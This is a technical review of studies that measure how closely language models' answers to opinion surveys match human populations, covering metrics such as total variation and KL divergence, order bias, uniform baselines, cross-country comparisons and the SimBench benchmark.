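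GPT-4 came closest to the census of all the models, but its answers were nearer to the census shares than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. This is less bad than it sounds, because a model can be closer to an even split than to the public and still match the public better than an even split does. Suppose 90 per cent of people answer "no" and a model gives "no" a 65 per cent share. In total variation distance (TV), the model is 0.15 from an even split and 0.25 from the public, while an even split is 0.40 from the public.

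The prompts ask about "this person" without describing anybody, so a model might reasonably hedge, though 50 per cent is a poor estimate of the chance that a random person recently gave birth. Rewording the prompts barely changed the results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried eight other wordings on the models whose weights are public, including some that named the survey and one that told the model to answer as if it lived in an American household.

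The researchers also had models complete the whole questionnaire, with a summary of their earlier answers in each prompt. They collected 100,000 completed questionnaires per model, or 500 for GPT-4, mixed them with an equal number of real ones, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time for every model. With equal numbers from both sources, an accuracy of a implies a TV of at least 2a − 1, so the two sets of questionnaires are at least 0.8 apart. (The paper puts the figure at 0.9, which would require an accuracy of 95 per cent.)

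### Why divided groups look best represented

The second finding concerns comparisons between groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured match with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a group with shares pᵢ and a model with shares qᵢ is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

If the model is uniform over k options, every qᵢ is 1/k, which gives the identity between entropy and divergence from uniform mentioned earlier:

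KL(P‖U) = log₂ k + Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = log₂ k − H(P)

Since log₂ k is the same for every group, only the entropy of a group's own answers distinguishes it from the others, so the most divided group always looks best represented.

Suppose one group splits 90/10 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 55/45. Their entropies are 0.47 and 0.99 bits, so their divergences from a model that answers 50/50 are 0.53 and 0.01 bits. Their total variation distances from the model are 0.40 and 0.05. The model contains no information about either group, so its closeness to the second is not evidence that it absorbed that group's views, for example because the group wrote more of the training text. A third group that splits 10/90, and so mostly disagrees with the first, gets the same scores as the first.

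The paper's averages use the divergence in the other direction, KL(Q‖P), from the model to the group. With two options this ranks groups the same way (0.74 and 0.01 bits in the example), but with more options the ranking can differ. A group that splits 49/49/2 has a higher entropy than one that splits 75/12.5/12.5, yet it is further from uniform by this measure, at 0.98 bits against 0.55, because the divergence rises steeply as any option's share approaches zero. For the paper's measure, the correlation with entropy therefore has to be observed in the data.

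When the researchers compared each model with the populations of the 50 states, the states with the most even answers appeared best represented, both before and after the adjustment for order. Using the match scores of the earlier studies, they found similar trends in the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA and in cross-national surveys with about 2,300 questions and 60 countries.

This supports the suspicion that OpinionQA's base models came closest to moderates and people with low incomes because these groups are more evenly divided. Their answers are the closest to uniform among ideological and income groups, and the same is true of Protestants and Catholics, the religious groups that the base models matched best. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models represented poorly, give the answers furthest from uniform for their age and marital status. Near-uniform answers can therefore explain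 the match with moderates without assuming that the training text came mainly from them.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups after post-training could also be an artefact of order and letter bias, but the evidence for this is thinner. Because of the cost, they left OpenAI's models out of the Pew comparison, including text-davinci-003, the model best known for that shift. Text-davinci-003 was also closer to people with high incomes, and entropy alone would predict the opposite. Before the researchers randomised the answer order, three large post-trained models (Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models) did not follow the entropy trend on the Pew questions. At least Llama 2 70B Chat followed it afterwards.

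### Newer models often have the opposite problem

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, used the same census data in prompts that describe a person and ask, for instance, whether they earn more than $50,000. Across 17 models, base models gave probabilities too close to 0.5, while post-trained models gave probabilities too close to 0 or 1, even when the outcome was uncertain.

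The outputs of both kinds of model still strongly predicted which people were more likely to have the outcome. Near-uniform answers to bare census questions therefore don't show that a model has learned nothing about Americans.

Several studies from 2026 suggest that concentrated answers are now more typical than uniform ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures the chance that two answers from the same source agree, which is 1/k if the source chooses uniformly among k options and 1 if it always gives the same answer. Before any training on survey data, three of the four models gave more concentrated answers than people did on all three surveys, two American and one cross-national. The prompts stated the respondent's demographic group. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, the entropy of answers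 to OpinionQA questions with a persona averaged 9 per cent of its maximum.

*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) reports a less complete collapse on a psychological questionnaire with five answer categories. With no persona in the prompt, 60 per cent of answers fell on the midpoint and none on the second or fourth category. The entropy was 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for people and a maximum of 2.32. Measuring variance would not have revealed the problem, because the remaining answers were at the two ends of the scale.

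Order bias could still explain these answers, in which case averaging over orders would spread them almost evenly across the options, as it did in the census test. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) provides evidence against this. It drew 33 answers per item from each model, 21 with the options in one order and 12 with them reversed. In 82.7 per cent of item-model pairs, all 33 answers were the same, and no adjustment for order could spread identical answers evenly. Reversing the order moved answers towards the first option by only about 2 percentage points on average. The items asked for a verdict, though, and models may answer survey questions differently.

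Concentration also changes which groups look well represented. A model that always gives the first answer has a TV of 0.10 from the group that splits 90/10 and 0.45 from the group that splits 55/45, so the one-sided group now appears to be the better match. This holds only if the model picks the group's majority answer. The same model has a TV of 0.90 from the group that splits 10/90.

Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer 498 contentious OpinionQA questions as a member of various demographic groups. They then tested whether the model's answers and the group's could plausibly come from the same distribution. For every group, the test rejected this on at least 75 per cent of questions. It rejected a match for roughly a third of the groups on the questions where people agreed most,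 and for nearly all of them on the most divisive questions. The match was worse where human answers had higher entropy, the reverse of the trend in the census test.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the model may not respond well enough to prompts about groups, or that its developers may have guarded it against taking positions on controversial topics. Answers that are too concentrated would also produce this result. The comparison by Hong and colleagues is across questions, while the census paper's is across groups, so the findings don't directly contradict each other.

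### Order bias and answer formats in later studies

Later work confirms that the order of the options affects models' answers, but findings differ on which position models favour. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine post-trained models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, with ten kinds of change to the wording or the options and 25 repetitions of each version. All nine favoured whichever option came last. Llama-3.1-8B chose one option more than 20 times as often when that option was listed last rather than first.

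People show a similar bias when an interviewer reads the options aloud, but tend towards the first option when they read the list themselves. The resemblance may be superficial, because a single model can lean both ways. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first option by 16 points when it restated its view openly and towards the last by 23 points when it answered yes or no. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, likewise concludes from earlier studies that the size of the bias is well established but not its direction. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the same position up to 92 per cent of the time. Telling models that the order is random does not remove the bias.

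Reversing the answer scale can shift a model's answers by more than the differences between groups that researchers want to study. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that it moved the mean answers of a small model, Phi-3-mini, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1's OpinionQA scores for Democrats and Republicans, on a scale of the same length, differ by only 0.05. Rupprecht and colleagues found that larger models are steadier. After a change to the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-1.5-Pro gave exactly the same distribution in more than half of cases, while Llama-3.2-1B did so in fewer than 5 per cent.

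Increasing model size may not fully solve the problem, however. On logic questions, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) still finds extreme preferences for "yes" or "no" in current post-trained and reasoning models.

Part of the problem comes from reading answers from token probabilities, as the census test did. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch et al., 2025) compared eight ways of getting an answer from ten open models, using personas built from real American and German respondents. It measured how often a simulated person kept the same answer after the options were reversed and their letters removed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, token probabilities scored 0.27, having the model write one of the permitted answers scored 0.74, and classifying a free-text reply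 scored 0.76.

Written answers also matched groups better in some surveys. With other settings equal, they lowered the average TV by 0.29 compared with token probabilities for votes in the 2025 German election, but they brought no significant improvement for the 2016 American election. Letting a model reason first did not reliably help, and it can make the answers less varied. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), step-by-step reasoning produced answers heavily concentrated on a few options, most of all with Llama 4.

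Ahnert and colleagues caution that perfect consistency may not be desirable, since people with the same recorded attributes often vote differently. A model that gives all such people the same answer in every format would be perfectly robust, but its answers would vary too little.

Changing the answer format can even reverse a ranking of models. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small models on 158 OpinionQA questions about gender. With multiple-choice and free-text answers, Mistral-7B matched the public best and Gemma-12B worst. When the models instead rated their agreement with a statement based on each option, the order reversed, and all three seemed to match the public better.

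Merzlyakova and colleagues point out that the improvement is partly an artefact. Their method of turning ratings into an opinion distribution flattens the answers, and flat answers tend to score fairly well. They averaged the ratings for each option and rescaled the averages to add up to one. Average ratings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 become shares of 36, 27, 23 and 14 per cent, and a model that agreed equally with every statement would have an exactly uniform distribution.

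### Checks for comparing a model with a population

A study that compares a model with a population should report how well a uniform distribution matches the same people on the same questions. If the model does no better, its score is no evidence that it has captured their opinions. For post-trained models, the study also needs a baseline that always gives the group's majority answer, because a model that puts most of its probability on one answer can score well just by agreeing with groups whose members mostly agree with each other.

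Researchers should also randomise the order of the options and report entropy both for single prompts and after averaging over orders. If the two differ greatly, much of the apparent variety comes from the shuffling.

Finally, they should check that the answers change with the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this by comparing the model's entropy with the public's, question by question. A more direct check is to score each of the model's distributions against the public's answers to a different question with the same number of options. This swap would not change the average score of a model that gives every option equal probability, as long as each question's public answers were used equally often. If a real model's average score hardly falls either, its match to the public depends little on what the questions asked.

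## GlobalOpinionQA: models compared with countries

OpinionQA and the census test compare models with one country. A comparison with many countries is harder to interpret because their opinions differ, so no single opinion distribution can match them all. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison with many countries at Anthropic, an AI company, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. The one model they tested is long out of date, but researchers still use their question set, GlobalOpinionQA. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses 969 questions and 15 countries, and notes that its figures aren't comparable with those of other evaluations because the methods for selecting questions and producing answers differ.

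The full set has 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about their values since 1981.

Anthropic had post-trained the model with human feedback and Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a short written list of principles. Most of the model's training text was in English and most of the feedback came from North Americans, although some of the principles favoured perspectives from outside the United States. Durmus and colleagues read the model's answers from the probabilities of the option letters. They scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over questions. Unlike OpinionQA's score, this one ignores the order of the options.

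### Three ways of asking

When the researchers asked the questions as written, the model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Shuffling the options left this result largely unchanged.

The researchers then began each question with a line asking how someone from a particular country would respond, and did this for six countries. The answers changed, and usually came to match the named country's answers more closely than any other country's.

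The researchers also asked the questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The model translated the questions, and native speakers who checked 100 of them rated the translations between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5. Asking in a language didn't make the model's answers most similar to those of the people who speak it. For example, when asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion.

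Naming a country in the prompt and translating the question into its language can produce different answers. One survey question asked whether the government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests, and 57 per cent of Turkish respondents said it should. The model chose the same option when asked how someone from Turkey would answer. When asked the question in Turkish, without being told to predict a Turkish person's answer, it chose the free-speech option.

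### Two questions in detail

Another question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent. In the surveys, 41.2 per cent of Americans chose it, as did 48.67 per cent of people in Turkey and 83.08 per cent in Russia. The total variation distance (TV) can't be smaller than the gap on any single option, so the model's TV was at least about 0.47 from the Turkish public, 0.82 from the Russian and 0.40 from the American, which was the closest.

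The other question asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The table below omits the fourth option, "not a moral issue". The "at most" entries are what remains after subtracting the reported shares from 100%.

| Answer | Model, no country named | Model, asked about Russia | Russian respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally unacceptable | 0.8% | 73.9% | about 31% |
| Morally acceptable | at most 31.9% | 0.5% | 42.1% |
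| Depends on the situation | 67.3% | at most 25.6% | at most 27% |

With no country in the prompt, the model mostly answered that it depends. With Russia in the prompt, it mostly answered with condemnation, and its written explanation cited Orthodox Christianity and traditional family values. The two distributions overlap little, but each puts more than two thirds of its probability on one option, and each has a TV of at least 0.40 from the Russian answers.

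The second distribution matched neither the spread of Russians' answers nor their majority answer, "morally acceptable", to which the model gave half a per cent. The prompt was about how "someone" from Russia would respond, and the best guess about one person is the majority answer, so perhaps the model should have concentrated its probability, but on "morally acceptable".

Suppose a researcher pooled equal numbers of answers from the two prompts. The pool would look fairly varied, and 37 per cent of the answers would be "morally unacceptable", close to the true figure. But at most 16 per cent would be "morally acceptable", whereas 42 per cent of Russians gave that answer. The variety would come from switching between two prompts, not from how Russians divide.

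Durmus and colleagues picked these questions as illustrations, so they don't tell us how common such errors were, but they do show that a model's answers can be closer on average to Russia's than to any other country's while individual answers are caricatures. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), a study based on the European Social Survey, explains why this is hard to detect. Naming a country may move a model's answers towards what people there think, or towards what others say about them. The results usually look the same, and differ only where the country's reputation is wrong.

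### Why a result has to name its population

On the democracy question, American and Russian opinion are at least 0.42 apart in TV distance. TV distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a model's distances from the two countries must add up to at least 0.42. Any single distribution must therefore be at least 0.21 from one of them. A model that gave "a strong economy" 62 per cent would be midway between the two countries' figures for that answer and match neither.

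The same holds for Jensen-Shannon distance, and for averages over many questions. Sorensen and colleagues measured a distance of 0.26 between American and Japanese answers, so no model that gives everyone the same answers can score above 0.87 for both countries. Training can't remove this limit, so a developer can only choose which country the model's answers will be far from, or have the model answer differently depending on whom it is asked about.

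A claim that a model "matches human opinion" on such questions is incomplete unless it specifies which people and, arguably, which year. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three successive waves of the World Values Survey, using 75 questions that appear in all three. Both models matched the latest wave best. The comparison covers only countries whose answers the models already matched about as closely as the all-country average did, so the pattern may not hold in other countries.

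### Which countries recent models match

Liu and colleagues also ran a larger test, with eight models, 66 countries and regions, and 144 questions from the survey's latest wave. They asked the models for percentages without naming a country, and scored the answers on OpinionQA's scale. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). Its developer is Chinese, but China was among the six countries it matched worst.

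The ranking has been fairly stable since. Liu and colleagues' later *Speak vs. Know* reports that the United States ranked first for all six models tested, with scores from 0.892 to 0.927. Chile ranked between second and seventh, and Canada between third and ninth. These scores, too, are for described distributions.

A country can rank high even if the model has learned little about it. Mongolia, for example, ranks high in large part because its answers are evenly divided. Liu, Kaneko and Chu also compared each country with the average of all the countries' distributions. For most countries, this average fitted better than DeepSeek-R1's answers did, even for Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, which were among the countries the model matched best. The average fitted the United States about as well as the model did, so the model's top score for Americans partly reflects how close American answers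 are to the average. The model still matched some developed countries better than the average did, but it did worse than the average on poorer ones such as Myanmar, Egypt and Libya.

Other researchers place models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries along two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression values. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) asked models to answer as a "typical person", and their answers fell among the Catholic countries of Europe. When the prompt named a country, the answers moved towards that country's position but consistently did not reach it. They also varied much less than people's answers.

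Nguyen (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared a dozen models with 88 countries and likewise found that the models clustered near Western, English-speaking positions. But changing only the tone of the prompt could move a model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between actual countries. So the finding that models generally lean towards the West seems reliable, but a claim that a model resembles one particular country probably isn't.

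Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models match the country that built them. They used a single question, how important God is in one's life on a scale from 1 to 10, and asked three models to answer it as members of 63 demographic groups, 100 times each. The table gives the Wasserstein distance divided by its maximum, so lower values mean a closer match. Slovakia stands in for Poland, which the survey's latest wave doesn't cover.

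| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma3-12B (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model's answers were closest to those of its own country, and the distance between the Chinese model, Qwen, and Chinese respondents was the largest of all. Qwen tended to answer 7 or 8, whereas 52 per cent of Chinese respondents answered 1.

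Gemma made a different error on the United States. Its usual answer was 7, close to the American mean of 6.7, but 39 per cent of Americans answered 10 and another cluster answered 1, so most people were a long way from 7. (The paper describes Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every group, including Chinese ones. That is hard to reconcile with the table, since a model that always answers 7 would be about 0.47 from a population with China's mean of 2.8.) One question and three fairly small models are enough to refute a general rule that models favour their home country, but not to establish what happens instead.

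### Religion in Asian surveys

*Mind the Gap* compared models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. GPT-4o-Mini matched the surveys less closely on questions that mention religion, scoring 0.902 on OpinionQA's scale, compared with 0.952 on other questions. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 0.899 and 0.946.

Even poor guesses score well on this scale, so the drop may be more serious than it looks. The open models in the study did worse on other measures. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.95 in Taiwan, apparently on the non-religious questions, but its Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.88 when it was asked in English, close to the maximum of 1. An overall score for "Asian opinion" can therefore hide a topic on which a model is almost entirely wrong, and religion is an important topic in many of these countries.

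### Whether a local language helps

The 2023 finding that translation didn't help has not held up well, although the later evidence is mixed. Liu, Kaneko and Chu used the survey's official translations to test eight languages in ten countries, choosing countries where every respondent had used the same language. Using the local language improved the match in over 82 per cent of 240 comparisons. These are the scores for two of the countries, averaged over the eight models.

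| Prompt | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Told to answer as a member of the country | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| The same, with five real distributions as examples | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

Switching to the country's language raises the score by between 0.016 and 0.033 in every row, about as much as naming the country does. The two gains also add together, so the two changes can't have exactly the same effect. Models differ in some ways that the averages don't show. For GPT-5, naming China raised the score from 0.835 to 0.895, while switching to Chinese raised it only to 0.860. Switching to German without naming Germany lowered GPT-5's score very slightly.

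Two of the differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Durmus and colleagues read token probabilities from one model, whereas the later study had several newer models write percentages. Durmus and colleagues also asked a harder question, whether prompting in a language made the model's answers closest to those of its speakers. A model's answers can move towards China's and still be closer to those of the United States. DeepSeek-R1's score for China rose from 0.817 to 0.850 when the prompt was in Chinese, still below its score of 0.897 for the United States in English.

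In *Mind the Gap*, how much closer a model gets to a country's opinion depends on the measure. Asking Gemma-3-12B about religion in Sinhala instead of English reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its answers and Sri Lankan opinion from 0.47 to 0.32. The Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, fell only from 0.49 to 0.47. The divergence fell by 0.07 for Llama in Taiwan and by 0.05 for Mistral-7B in Korea, but the Hellinger distance didn't change for either. Both measures compare the same two sets of shares, so an improvement in only one of them is weak evidence that the answers got much closer.

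*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) gives perhaps the clearest evidence of how much prompting in local languages helps. The researchers asked four models to predict how appropriate people in 90 societies would find everyday behaviours. The models' predictions varied less between societies than people's ratings did. The researchers then repeated the task in local languages for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. This recovered 22 to 69 per cent of the missing variation, depending on the model, and reduced the error within societies by 0.02 to 0.11 points on the rating scale, but every model still made the societies too similar.

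Such compression would also help explain why an average of all countries is so hard to beat. A model whose estimates stay near the middle does reasonably well for countries with typical opinions and badly for unusual ones.

### Differences inside a country

All these comparisons treat a country as one population. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that this hides a lot of disagreement, and that it's unclear what a model should do about it. Suppose half of a country splits 80 to 20 on a yes-or-no question and the other half splits 20 to 80. The national distribution is 50 to 50. A model that reproduced it would match the country exactly but have a TV distance of 0.30 from each half.

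Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, measured how much groups within Europe differ. They used the European Social Survey's 2023 and 2024 answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They put 47 questions about values and opinions to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, asking each question 20 times in English. They then scored how close each respondent's answers were to each model's most frequent answers, from 0 to 1.

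The gap between Sweden, the best-matched country, and Bulgaria, the worst, was 0.09. Across the whole sample, Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims, the lowest-scoring religious group. People who felt most comfortable about their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who felt least comfortable. More educated people also scored higher, while women scored only 0.01 higher than men. Some of the religious gap may come from questions on gender equality and same-sex couples, for which most models produced either answers supporting equal rights or refusals.

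The differences between countries hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other attributes. Sweden and Bulgaria therefore probably don't differ just because Sweden has more of the well-matched kinds of people. Country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation in people's scores, depending on the model, at least as much as 15 social and demographic attributes together. Country and attributes combined explained 28 to 43 per cent, which left more than half of the variation between people unexplained.

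How much country explains depends on the questions. On 21 questions about personal values, such as how much one resembles a person who cares about tradition, country explained much less for most of the models. Answers about current political issues may partly reflect a country's media and politics.

This score can't show whether a model reproduces a group's opinion distribution, because it reduces each model to one answer per question. That discards more information about some models than others. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all its valid replies on 77 per cent of questions, while DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15 per cent. The score also favours answers near the middle of a scale, because they are never very far from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, the two models that tended to choose the midpoint, had the highest overall scores, 0.745 and 0.708. Wightman and colleagues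 found that people's tendency to give extreme answers could not explain the main pattern of differences between groups, although it may contribute for those two models.

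## SimBench: questions on which people agree and questions on which they do not

How well a model matches people should depend on how much those people disagree, because evenly spread answers fit a divided public and concentrated answers fit one that mostly agrees. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) measured this relationship across thousands of questions, using 45 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters.

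SimBench, released in October 2025, puts 20 existing datasets into one multiple-choice format. They include OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and large surveys from Africa, Europe and Latin America, as well as choices between lotteries, moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, personality tests and ratings of jokes. The general-population part has 7,167 cases, each pairing a question with a broad group, such as American workers on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Another 6,343 cases pair survey questions with narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

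Hu and colleagues told each model that it was a group of people with certain shared characteristics. They read the base models' answers from token probabilities, but asked post-trained models to write what percentage of the group would choose each option.

### A score with the uniform baseline at zero

If P is the people's distribution, Q the model's and U the uniform one, the SimBench score is

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

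A perfect match scores 100, and a model as far from people as the uniform baseline scores 0. On the water question, where the uniform model's TV is 0.30, the model that always answers "very" scores −67 and the reversed model scores −100. On OpinionQA's scale, the model that always answers "very" had scored the same as the uniform model.

The formula fails when people split exactly evenly, because the divisor is then zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the uniform baseline's average TV over the whole dataset, so the baseline scores 0 only on average. If the divisor is 0.335, the average for the general-population cases, the baseline scores 100 on a question that splits people 50/50 and −34 on one that splits them 95/5.

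Small samples also prevent a score of 100 on some of the data. The lottery questions have an average of 17 answers each, and a set of questions about number patterns has about 10 per question. If a population is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, a sample of ten people will differ from that split by a TV of 0.12 on average, so even a model that gave the population's true shares would lose points. These two datasets make up 1,000 of the 7,167 cases.

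Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had the highest score, 40.80 averaged over both parts of the benchmark. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1 34.52, while most models scored below 20. Ten models scored below 0, but only seven were worse than the uniform baseline by average TV. The counts differ because the score penalises errors more heavily in datasets where people's answers are close to evenly split, since the divisor is smaller there.

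A model can get a middling score by being too concentrated as well as by being too flat. If people split 70/30 and a model predicts 82/18, it scores 40, even though its prediction is closer to people's answers (a TV of 0.12) than to a uniform distribution (0.32). Hu and colleagues take the top score to mean that Claude's predictions are closer to uniform than to people's answers, but the score alone doesn't show this.

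All these scores date from 2025, and Hu and colleagues repeat the headline figures in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026. Newer models would probably do better. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, and across eight models they correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But longer reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score dropped slightly, to 39.46, when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens before answering.

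The strongest models did best on ordinary survey questions and worse on choices between actions. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found a similar gap on a different benchmark with its own 100-point scale, where simulations averaged 65.9 on tests of attitudes and 56.1 on tests of behaviour. On SimBench, even the strongest models often did worse than a uniform guess on questions about manipulativeness, conspiracy beliefs and the funniness of jokes. Hu and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave well may stop it from simulating people with objectionable attitudes. This is plausible for manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs but less obviously so for jokes.

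### The gain from post-training shrinks as people disagree

Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by the normalised entropy of people's answers, which is the entropy divided by its maximum possible value. They grouped the questions by this entropy and calculated how much post-training changed the average score in each group for 13 pairs of base and post-trained models.

The gain from post-training fell almost in a straight line as entropy rose, with a correlation of −0.942. It was as high as 40 points on the questions with the most agreement and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8. Above that, the post-trained models did worse than their base versions. With two options, an entropy of 0.8 means a split of about 76 to 24. The water question, at 0.82, is just above that level.

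Because the correlation is between averages, it makes entropy look like a better predictor than it is for single questions. Hu and colleagues also ran a regression on about 208,000 individual predictions, in which the dataset, the model and the entropy together explained only 17 per cent of the variation in TV. The effects of entropy still had the same direction as in the averages. As entropy goes from 0 to 1, TV falls by 0.25 for base models and rises by 0.10 for post-trained ones. Based on the regression's coefficients, the two versions of Qwen2.5-72B have equal predicted TV at an entropy of 0.82, and those of OLMo-2-13B, a weaker model, at 0.67.

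Two invented models show why the lines cross. One always gives the majority answer, and the other always splits its answers 50/50. The last two columns of the table give each model's TV from people's answers.

| People's answers | Normalised entropy | Always the majority answer | Always 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 75/25 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

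A model that always gives the majority answer is wrong by exactly the share of people who disagree with the majority. That is a twentieth of them on the first question and half of them on the last. The flat model's error is the majority's share minus 0.5, so the two draw level when three quarters of people agree. The entropy there is 0.81, almost exactly where the real models cross. (With four options and a minority that divides equally over the other three, it is 0.77.)

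Neither invented model contains any information about how divided people are on a given question. The crossing at 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that base models contain this information, since flat answers would produce the same crossing, just as they produced the apparent match with divided groups in the census test. The averaged divisor weakens the evidence further, because it lets a uniform guess score highly on questions that divide people.

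The invented models exaggerate the contrast. On the 95/5 question, switching from the flat model to the concentrated one would gain about 119 points at a divisor of 0.335, three times the largest gain Hu and colleagues measured. The switch also helps only if the concentrated model favors the majority's answer, as text-davinci-003 often did for Democrats.

### Covering a distribution or seeking its peak

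Hu and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the different objectives of the two kinds of training. Both objectives can be written as minimising a Kullback-Leibler divergence, but in opposite directions.

A base model's loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. This average equals H(P) + KL(P‖Q), and H(P), the entropy of the text itself, does not depend on the model. Minimising the loss therefore minimises

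KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) use the same equivalence to argue that base models simulate people better. If writers sometimes give an answer, the divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for that answer approaches zero. This objective is called mass-covering because the model has to leave some probability on every answer in the data.

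Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward r minus a penalty, of strength τ, for moving away from the original model Q₀:

J(Q) = Σ qᵢrᵢ − τ KL(Q‖Q₀)

Let σ be the best policy from Dierking and colleagues' formula (the original probabilities times exp(rᵢ/τ), rescaled). Then J(Q) equals −τ KL(Q‖σ) plus a constant, so training minimises

KL(Q‖σ) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/σᵢ)

Here an option that the model never chooses adds nothing to the sum, even if σ gives it a large share. The model can concentrate on one likely option and ignore others, which is why this objective is called mode-seeking (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

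For a 50/50 target, a model that answers 99/1 has a divergence of 2.33 bits in the mass-covering direction and 0.92 bits in the mode-seeking direction. If the model always gives the same answer, the mass-covering divergence becomes infinite, while the mode-seeking divergence rises only to 1 bit.

This account is incomplete because both divergences reach zero when the model equals its target. A model can represent any distribution over a handful of options, so it need not miss any part of the target. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy under the penalised objective gives some probability to every option that the original model might choose. If two answers earn the same reward, the best policy keeps the original ratio between them, so a 50/50 split would remain.

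The concentration must then come mainly from rewards that favour one answer, or from training that stops before reaching the optimum. *SAGE* (2026) describes how, in tasks where the reward for a reply is either 1 or 0, this kind of training increasingly concentrates probability on replies the original model already favoured.

*TMPO* (2026), which trains diffusion models (often used to generate images), makes a related argument. It credits the mass-covering objective with a guarantee from Pinsker's inequality that no option's share can be off by more than √(KL/2), with the divergence in natural logarithms. But the inequality bounds total variation distance, which is the same in both directions, so a small mode-seeking divergence gives the same guarantee. The difference is in the target, which is the shares in the training text for pretraining and those shares reweighted by the reward for reinforcement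 learning.

Hu and colleagues tested OLMo-2, an open model, after each stage of its training, and its scores don't fit the simple account well either.

| Size | Base model | After example replies | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
| 13 billion | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
| 32 billion | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

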